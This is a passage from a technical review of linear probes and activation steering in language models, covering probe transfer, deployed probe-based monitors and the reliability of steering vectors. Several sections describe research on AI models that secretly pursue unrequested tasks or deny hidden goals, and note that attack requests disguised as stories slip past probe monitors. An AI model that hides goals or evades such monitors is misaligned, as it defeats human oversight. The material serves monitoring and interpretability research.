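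Here u is the weight vector of the probe under test, v is that of a reference probe trained on the new data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data with both classes included. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the new texts, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the similarity is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

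Suppose the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.0001, with no correlation. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but their weighted cosine is 0.98 because the second coordinate hardly affects either score. The weighted cosine uses Σ, while Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse, because the weighted cosine compares weights rather than activations. It also differs from the causal inner product, which uses one matrix of word vectors for all tasks.

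Ying and colleagues derived the link between this similarity and transfer in their paper on comparing probes. Assume equally common classes with mean difference δ, let v be the Fisher direction for the new data, and write s and z for the signal-to-noise ratios of u and v on that data. As shown earlier, the full covariance equals the within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ. If u has a within-class variance of 1, then u · δ = s, and the three parts of the formula become:

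- uᵀΣv = s(1 + z²/4)
- uᵀΣu = 1 + s²/4
- vᵀΣv = z²(1 + z²/4)

Combining them gives

cos_Σ(u, v) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as z grows. If each class's scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both quantities rise steeply around s = 0 and flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line with a slope of 1/√π, or about 0.56.

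| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

They tested this on 24 data sets: ten on truthfulness, six on predicting gender and eight on general language tasks. In each test they used half of the new data to train the reference probe and estimate Σ, then measured the AUROC on the other half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight line explains.

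| Model and data | R², weighted cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Three other layers of the 70-billion-parameter model gave values of 0.96 to 0.99. The correlations between coordinates are essential. Using only each coordinate's variance lowered R² from 0.94 to 0.002 on the general language tasks.

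The linear fit also depends on a good reference probe. With a mean-difference probe as v, R² on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.79. Agreement with a poor reference mostly measures shared noise, as the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1 and δ = (2, 2) shows. There, a probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.56 but a weighted cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference, because the same noise dominates both scores. The Fisher probe has an AUROC of 0.92 but a weighted cosine of only 0.28 with the mean difference.

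The slope changes when the classes are unbalanced or when even the best linear probe for a task is weak. R² fell to 0.84 in simulations that mixed several degrees of class imbalance, and to 0.67 in simulations that mixed several degrees of probe weakness. As discussed earlier, z is probably overestimated, but this has little effect on the straight line because the slope at z = 4 is only about 11% below its limit.

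The main practical drawback is that the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new data. A developer who has those can measure the original probe's AUROC directly or train a better probe. The similarity helps explain known failures and compare many probes at once, but it cannot predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised method might one day supply the reference.

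### Mean-difference, logistic and attention probes

If the training data matter most, changing the estimator should make less difference than changing the texts. Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four applied either the mean difference or logistic regression to either the last token or an average over tokens. The fifth, an attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token before applying a linear classifier.

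| Behaviour | Best AUROC on texts like those in training | Best AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000, three probes | 0.722, logistic with averaging |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996, attention | 0.774, logistic with averaging |
| Sycophancy | 0.976, mean difference at the last token | 0.879, mean difference at the last token |

For high-stakes situations, averaging the mean-difference scores gave 0.737 on new texts, only 0.037 less than the best probe. Every probe's score dropped by 0.20 to 0.28 on new texts.

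The deception result combines two different test sets. The honest and deceptive training examples had identical answers and differed only in their instructions. The first test set had the same structure, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the second, the answers differed, and no probe exceeded 0.706. A logistic probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached 0.964 on the second set with Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the higher score mainly to model size.

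The best way to combine tokens depended on where the evidence appeared in the text. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, so the two last-token probes did worst, at about 0.69. In the sycophancy data, replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final words. Averaging diluted this difference, while the attention probe learned to give more weight to tokens near the end. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their sycophancy probes only detect repetition of the user's words, which also occurs in honest agreement.

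With very few positive examples, adding data matters more than refining the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra negatives helped when there were one to ten positives, but raised AUROC by only 0 to 0.01 when there were 50 to 150. They also had a language model write new spam messages modelled on the few real ones. Doubling the positives with these synthetic messages raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the language model's writing style.

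### When nonlinear probes help

*Telling FIBS* tests flexible probes with much more varied data, which consists of 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. A linear probe and a small neural network read the same token at the same layers, so a difference in their performance measures the benefit of nonlinearity. Two larger probes also combine information across tokens and layers. One uses the covariance of the activations over the text, and the other is a small transformer.

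The main test was detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a task that its user had not requested. Except on the smallest models and Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the four probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the neural network 0.94 and the two larger probes 0.98. Nonlinearity alone therefore added 0.05, and using more of the text added another 0.04. The study does not explain why Kimi K3 differed.

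On the largest models, the probes kept improving as the training data grew from 3,000 examples to the full set. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider at a 1% false positive rate, where the covariance-based probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

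After each of the agent's steps, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes", rather than applying the probe directly to the agent's actions. For a linear probe, this comparison cancels any offset that the two activations share, which makes scores from different contexts easier to compare.

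Asking the question also gathers the evidence in one place, and much of it may then be available without a probe. In eight models trained to pursue and deny a hidden goal, the transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. The models' probabilities for "Yes" and "No" did about as well, at 0.913.

One of these models had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers. When the prompt described such a customer, the probe almost always recognised the model's denials of this goal as false (AUROC 0.997). When the prompt described a free user, the AUROC for the same denials was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when the prompt describes a free user. If so, no classifier of those activations, linear or nonlinear, could fully solve the problem.

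### Long prompts and deployed probes

The clearest comparison of curvature and averaging as causes of probe failure comes from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests. They also hid such requests in code-filled prompts of up to nearly a million tokens. They chose every threshold on short prompts, with a heavy penalty for flagging ordinary traffic.

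| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
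| Sum of the highest scores from 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The first two probes compute the same kind of linear score for each token and differ only in how they combine the scores. Changing how the scores are combined reduced missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%. The attention probe first passes every activation through a small neural network, so it can represent curved boundaries, but it still missed 88% of long attacks. On short attacks, the most flexible probes missed only about five percentage points fewer than the plain linear one. On this task, averaging therefore caused far more failures than the inability to represent curved boundaries.

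The misses follow from the dilution described earlier. An attack of 100 tokens that each score 10 raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. Taking the highest score instead preserves the 10, but then a single high-scoring harmless token can trigger a false alarm. If harmless tokens' scores are independent and standard normal, a threshold of 4 flags about 3% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens. With 900,000 tokens, about 28 would exceed the threshold by chance, so the monitor would flag practically every prompt of that length.

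Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum reduces this noise. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the same threshold is almost 13 standard deviations away, while the attack still scores 10. In practice, neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, which reduces the benefit. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe of this kind for their further experiments. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the computing resources.

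Their results may exaggerate the benefit of flexible probes. On 12 public data sets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same tasks. They attribute the gap to training settings designed for larger probes, and the linear probes for Gemini used the same training infrastructure. Attention probes still beat the logistic baseline, with a median of 0.975. The largest improvement was on questions of everyday morality, from 0.83 to 0.94.

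Other laboratories also use linear probes, mainly because they require so little computation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe's training gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the decision, so the probe doesn't have to classify the harmless beginning of a harmful text as harmful. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic. The research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists both Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having deployed cascades that start with a probe.

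In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI treat logistic regression on one layer as the standard baseline. One improvement they study is to describe the monitoring task in a prompt and apply a linear probe to the resulting activations. Like the follow-up questions in *Telling FIBS*, this changes the probe's input but keeps the flat decision boundary.

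Disguised requests remain difficult for all of these methods. When Kramár and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite attack requests as parts of a story, the probe they selected missed 42% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts, missed 21%.

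## Steering with one fixed vector

A probe only has to read an activation, but steering works only if the later layers respond to an edited activation in the intended way. The usual edit, which adds a multiple αδ of the mean difference to every activation, rests on four premises:

- The same shift suits every input.
- The effect grows in proportion to α.
- The later layers can process the shifted activation.
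- A direction that separates the two classes also influences the behaviour.

Suppose m(x) measures the behaviour, for example as the model's score for the answer that shows it minus the score for the answer that does not. If m is smooth, a small edit changes it by about

α g(x)·δ + ½α² δᵀH(x)δ,

where g(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast m rises along each coordinate, and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change. The fourth premise requires g(x)·δ to be positive on average, and the first requires it to be positive and similar for every input. The second requires the term with α² to be small. The third matters for large edits, which can carry an activation to places where the approximation fails.

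A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still move many inputs the wrong way. With δ = (4, 3), an input whose gradient is (1, −1) gains 1 per unit of α, while an input whose gradient is (1, −2) loses 2. If three quarters of inputs are of the first kind and a quarter are of the second, the average effect is +0.25 per unit of α.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effects of steering vectors vary greatly between behaviours and between inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. For each behaviour, they computed δ at layer 13 from 250 pairs of answers, added it with α = 1, and measured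 the change in m on 500 new questions.

Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. At 50%, steering was as likely to lower m on a given question as to raise it. These figures count any decrease, however small, so the model's answer to those questions may not have changed.

Building δ from different prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers tried seven formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer itself, and none was clearly best. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain the low values, because vectors from a single format pointed in almost the same direction when each came from at least 200 pairs. Vectors with very different directions can therefore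 steer a behaviour about equally well, so a successful steering vector need not be the one direction that represents the behaviour.

The best predictors of steering success came from the training activations. One was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between δ and the individual differences averaged to get it. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer questions that steering shifted the wrong way. If many differences of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of c, the length of their mean and its average cosine with them are both √c. When c is 0.09, δ has a cosine of only 0.3 with a typical difference.

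Braun points out that agreement also depends on how researchers pair the examples. The pairing does not affect δ. Suppose two honest activations are (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two deceptive ones are (1, 0) and (1, 2). Matching them by the second coordinate gives a difference of (1, 0) for both pairs and an agreement of 1. Crossing the pairs gives differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2), whose agreement with the same δ is only 0.45. Low agreement may therefore come from badly matched texts or from an inconsistent concept.

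The other predictor was how well the two classes separate along δ, measured as the gap between their means divided by their spread. This is the signal-to-noise ratio of a mean-difference probe, so the result supports the fourth premise because, on average, behaviours that a probe along δ detects better are also easier to steer. The evidence comes from one model and from questions with two possible answers.

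### The cylindrical hypothesis

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues propose that steering can be unpredictable even if every concept has a fixed direction. They also cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which class separation did not consistently predict steering success.

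Gao and colleagues start from a single prompt and define d as the step from its activation to one that would produce the target concept. They write d as a sum of contributions from many concepts. Each contribution has a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel. A steering vector estimated from other prompts points only partly along d, and its perpendicular part upsets this balance. Depending on the direction of that part, the imbalance strengthens either the target concept or competing concepts. Gao and colleagues picture a cylinder around d, divided into sectors where steering works easily or poorly.

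They prove that d does not reliably determine which sectors are favourable if there are more concepts than dimensions. For example, in a plane with the concept vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the step (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together. However, the proof allows any mixture of concepts. If only a few concepts differ between the two activations, the compressed-sensing results discussed earlier imply that a decoder could often recover them exactly. The cancellation is not evidence for the hypothesis either, because it holds for any vector written as a sum. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

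In one experiment, the researchers gradually shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each test prompt's own d. With the perpendicular part at full size, the target concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also became incoherent sooner. This fits the hypothesis, but shrinking the perpendicular part also shortens the whole vector, so the difference in length alone might explain both effects.

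In another experiment, Gao and colleagues correlated steerability with sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and d. The correlation had a single peak as m + n varied, as they had predicted. But for each sum, they chose the values of m and n that gave the highest correlation, which makes a good fit easier to obtain.

A test of whether sectors are unpredictable compared pairs of prompts. If d determined the favourable sectors, prompts with similar d should respond at similar steering strengths. The correlation was −0.034, not significantly different from zero. It would also be near zero if judgments of when a concept first appears were noisy, or if the response depended on the whole activation and not just on d.

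Maps of the loss around single prompts offer more direct support. The researchers optimised a steering vector for one prompt under 20 different limits on its length, then used the main directions of variation among the resulting vectors to define the axis and cross-section of a cylinder. Regions of low and high loss stayed in roughly the same sectors of the cross-section along the axis. The effect of a deviation perpendicular to the axis therefore depends on its direction, but the maps do not establish that overlapping concepts are the cause.

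### Directions that are too sensitive

We can't tell from measurements at small strengths whether the effect keeps growing with α. Braun's steerability score, for example, is the slope of a straight line fitted to average effects for α between −1.5 and 1.5. If the true effect were 2α − α², it would peak at α = 1, fall to zero at α = 2 and become negative beyond that.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured the curvature that causes such reversals. They define a loss as the negative log-probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the steering vector shows how strongly the loss bends in each direction. The strongest curvature they estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the weakest, depending on the model, task and layer. They then corrected δ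 in three steps:

1. Compute δ from 20 pairs of contrasting examples.
2. Use gradients on 12 other prompts to estimate the 15 directions with the strongest curvature.
3. Subtract the components of δ along those directions.

The correction typically removes only 1–5% of the squared length of δ, so the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.97. Yet the corrected vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons of text generated by Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At layer 13 of Mistral, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The correction barely changed the prediction of the first token, but it helped over replies of 80 to 150 tokens, where each token depends on the ones before it and small disturbances can accumulate.

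The correction could beat the original vector even when steering did not work. On sycophancy, the original vector made answers less honest, and the correction only reduced this effect. Reversing the sign of the original vector did at least as well as the correction in 2 of 10 sycophancy conditions. In a sycophancy test on Llama, results were best with 5 directions removed and worse with 25.

The paper's claim that the sensitive directions reverse behaviour is less well supported. Steering along them alone gave "anti-steer" rates of 53% to 100%, but the paper counts an input as anti-steer if the steered model gives the undesired word a higher probability than the desired one, even if steering narrowed the gap. Braun and colleagues instead compared each input with and without steering. Random directions also gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, so a high rate is not specific to the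 sensitive directions.

The most sensitive directions overlapped with the directions of greatest variance no more than expected by chance, so a developer cannot find the sensitive directions from the covariance matrix and needs gradients from the later layers. The result also bears on the cylindrical hypothesis, because the corrected vector is still the same for every input. At least some failures therefore come from avoidable flaws in δ, not from differences between prompts.

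### Steering along a curve

A straight shift can also leave the curve along which natural activations lie, as it did with lists of numbers. To compare straight and curved paths, Wurgaft and colleagues used questions about months, letters and ages as well as weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method, manifold steering, has three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components and average those with the same correct answer.
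2. Fit a smooth curve through the averages, in their known order.
3. Replace the model's activation with a point on the curve, let the model continue, and repeat this for 50 points between two answers.

For comparison, they used points on the straight line between the same two averages. The table's correlations compare distances between average activations with distances along a curve fitted to the model's usual outputs. The last two columns measure how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering.

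| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On all four tasks, the straight path often made probability jump between distant answers instead of moving through neighbouring ones, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the answers.

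The researchers also worked backwards from the outputs. They searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of predictions, without requiring those activations to lie on the fitted curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

The largest contrast came from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so car positions that are far apart can have similar activations. However, the "outputs" here were probabilities computed from the distances between an activation and the averages used to fit the activation curve. Both curves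 therefore came from the same activations, which makes a high correlation likely. The predicted frames are better evidence, since the car moved smoothly when activations followed the curve but looked blurred or ambiguously placed when they followed a straight line.

These gains occur only at points between the two averages, because both paths have the same endpoints. A developer who moves an activation all the way from one average to the other gains nothing from the curve. The straight path in these experiments also differs from ordinary steering, because it replaces the activation with a point between two averages, whereas adding αδ keeps whatever is specific to the input.

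A fitted curve needs its own justification, because a smooth curve can pass through any set of averages in any order. The dispute over weekdays shows that the points on the curve between those averages may have no meaning. The method also needs values with a known order. A behaviour with only two classes, such as honest and deceptive, gives two averages, and the simplest curve through two points is a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues leave abstract behaviours such as sycophancy to future work.

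### Curveball steering

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only two classes. They use kernel principal component analysis, with a polynomial of degree 2 or 3, to map each activation to new coordinates built from products of the old ones. They move the activation along the difference between the class means in the new space, then convert it back. The conversion is approximate, so they also measure what it loses on the unedited activation and add that to the result. The same step in the new space shifts activations by different amounts and in different directions in the original space, depending on where they start.

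They compared this with adding a fixed mean-difference vector in two small models. For the first four behaviours, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the other four, it gives the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, fixed | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed |
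|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The fixed vector did better on half the behaviours in Llama, by a wide margin for rudeness and humour. In Phi it did better only on humour and tied on excitement. It hardly affected the multiple-choice answers in Phi but raised the scores for the four open-ended traits by 61 to 90 points. The weak multiple-choice results may therefore depend partly on the layer or strength, not only on the shape of the activation space.

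Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's advantage to curvature. On artificial data spread over patches of a sphere, Curveball and the fixed vector performed similarly when curvature was low, but the fixed vector pushed points far from the data when curvature was high. To estimate curvature in language models, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct activations. They used these networks to estimate the shortest distance between points through the data, then divided it by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. Many of the resulting ratios were well above 1.

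A high ratio can occur without curvature. If the reconstruction tripled every distance, this formula would give a ratio of 3 even for flat data. Ratios that vary between pairs of points are more informative, but the method also lengthens paths wherever the trained networks disagree, and they may disagree just because data are scarce.

The researchers also found that different clusters of activations needed different steering vectors, and that Curveball adapted to them. But in their main example, accepting correction in Llama, the fixed vector did slightly better than Curveball, so adapting to local differences doesn't guarantee better steering.

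### Steering vectors and concept features

A steering vector can change behaviour without pointing along the model's representation of the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break each steering vector into features. If the vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should be among the strongest.

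The right feature appeared in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance for any of the 20 combinations of method and layer. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, 20 random picks would include the right one about 0.12% of the time. Vectors computed analytically from activations aligned with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour came from gradient-based training and were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

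These results are evidence against the common inference that a concept must have a linear representation because a vector steers it. They do not show that the concept lacks one, because the autoencoder may split the concept among many features or learn a poor feature for it, and the feature labels may not match what the researcher means by the concept.

A mismatch is also compatible with a linear readout. If the later layers respond to β · x, any steering vector v with a positive β · v raises the response, however small the cosine between v and β. With β = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) raise the response equally, although the cosine between (1, 10) and β is about 0.1. The second vector could have more side effects, because it moves the activation ten times as far as it does along β in a direction that the readout ignores but other parts of the model might use. Behavioural tests cannot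 distinguish the two vectors unless they measure these side effects.

Conversely, a direction can separate the classes without affecting the output. Separation along δ predicted steering success across the 36 behaviours Braun and colleagues studied. This suggests that the fourth premise often holds roughly, but each new vector needs its own test.

### Measuring from the mean

The mean offset cancels in δ, but it does affect edits whose size depends on the activation's own projection. The simplest of these removes a direction u, the unit vector along δ:

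x − (u·x)u.

This sets every projection onto u to zero. In the example of honest and deceptive answers, u was (0.8, 0.6) and the class means were (3, 3) and (7, 6), which project to 4.2 and 9.2. The edit moves both projections to 0, which is 4.2 units past the honest mean. That distance is almost as large as the gap of 5 between the classes.

An affine edit measures the projection from a reference point c instead of the origin:

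x − (u·(x − c))u = x − (u·x)u + (u·c)u.

With c at the honest mean, both classes end up at 4.2, the usual value for honest answers. The two edits differ by the constant vector (u·c)u, so projecting through the origin is the same as making the affine edit and then adding an unplanned steering vector, −(u·c)u, to every activation.

That vector can be large. The round cloud described earlier has variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and an offset of length 637. If u has a cosine of just 0.1 with the offset, projecting through the origin moves the average activation by about 64 units, or 64 standard deviations along u.

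Edits that reverse a concept have the same problem. The reflection x − 2(u·x)u sends the class means' projections onto u from 4.2 and 9.2 to −4.2 and −9.2, so neither class lands where the other was. Reflecting about the overall mean, which projects to 6.7, swaps the two projections.

### When erasure by projection is optimal

In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that when activations have zero mean and identity covariance, projecting through the origin changes them least on average among all affine edits that leave no linear relation between the activations and the concept label. The result follows from LEACE, which with two classes measures the concept along the Fisher direction, relative to the overall mean μ, and removes it along δ. With identity covariance, the Fisher direction is the direction of δ. With zero mean, μ drops out and the edit becomes x − (u·x)u.

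The same reasoning shows that the projection is optimal under a weaker condition, namely that μ is perpendicular to δ and δ lies along a principal axis of the data. Even this condition is unlikely to hold at a layer with a large offset unless a developer subtracts the mean first.

Gaintseva and colleagues extend the idea from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Let s₁ and s₂ be the covariances between the activation and the labels for the old and new concepts, which point along the two mean-difference vectors. For a single pair of concepts, their solution simplifies to

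f(x) = x + (s₂ − s₁) (w₁·(x − μ)) / (w₁·s₁), where w₁ = Σ⁻¹s₁.

The edit measures how strongly the old concept is present, removes that amount of it, and adds the same amount of the new one. If s₂ is zero, the edit erases the old concept. Unlike a reflection, it does not turn the new concept into the old one.

In a test on the image generator SDXL, the reflection through the origin, its affine counterpart and MidSteer all replaced horses with motorcycles when the prompt asked for horses. On prompts that already asked for motorcycles, the two reflections lowered the images' similarity to motorcycles from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it unchanged.

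Another experiment in the same paper tested whether steering could replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest reported strength, the edit through the origin left toxicity almost unchanged, at 0.380 compared with 0.371 without steering. It also lowered the model's score for handling four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. The affine reflection lowered toxicity to 0.346 and MidSteer lowered it to 0.281, and neither reduced the score for unrelated concepts. Both affine methods use the covariance matrix as well as the mean, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the offset. It also does not compare MidSteer with adding αδ.

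### Moving only the activations that need it

An edit can also depend on where the projection lies relative to a probe's threshold. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared a fixed shift with two such edits in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. System prompts told the models to hide their mistakes or to treat distressed users dismissively, and the goal of steering was to restore honesty or compassion.

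All three methods used a direction that came from logistic regression and was close to the mean difference. The two new edits change only tokens below the threshold. One moves them to a fixed target on the other side, and the other reflects them across the threshold. If the threshold is 0, reflection moves a token at −3 to 3 and a token at −0.1 to 0.1, and leaves a token at 2 unchanged. A fixed shift of 4 would move these tokens to 1, 3.9 and 6, so the token already on the right side would move as far as the one that needed the most correction.

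In Llama, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 at their best settings, with similar coherence. The fixed shift reduced general capabilities the most and caused much more repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved capabilities best, while moving tokens to a target reduced them only when the researchers steered Llama towards honesty. The honesty direction also worked outside the settings its training examples came from, including on a standard honesty benchmark and in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

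All three methods move activations along the same straight line, so curvature cannot explain the differences between them. The fixed shift did more damage because it moved every token's activation by the same amount, whether or not it needed correcting.
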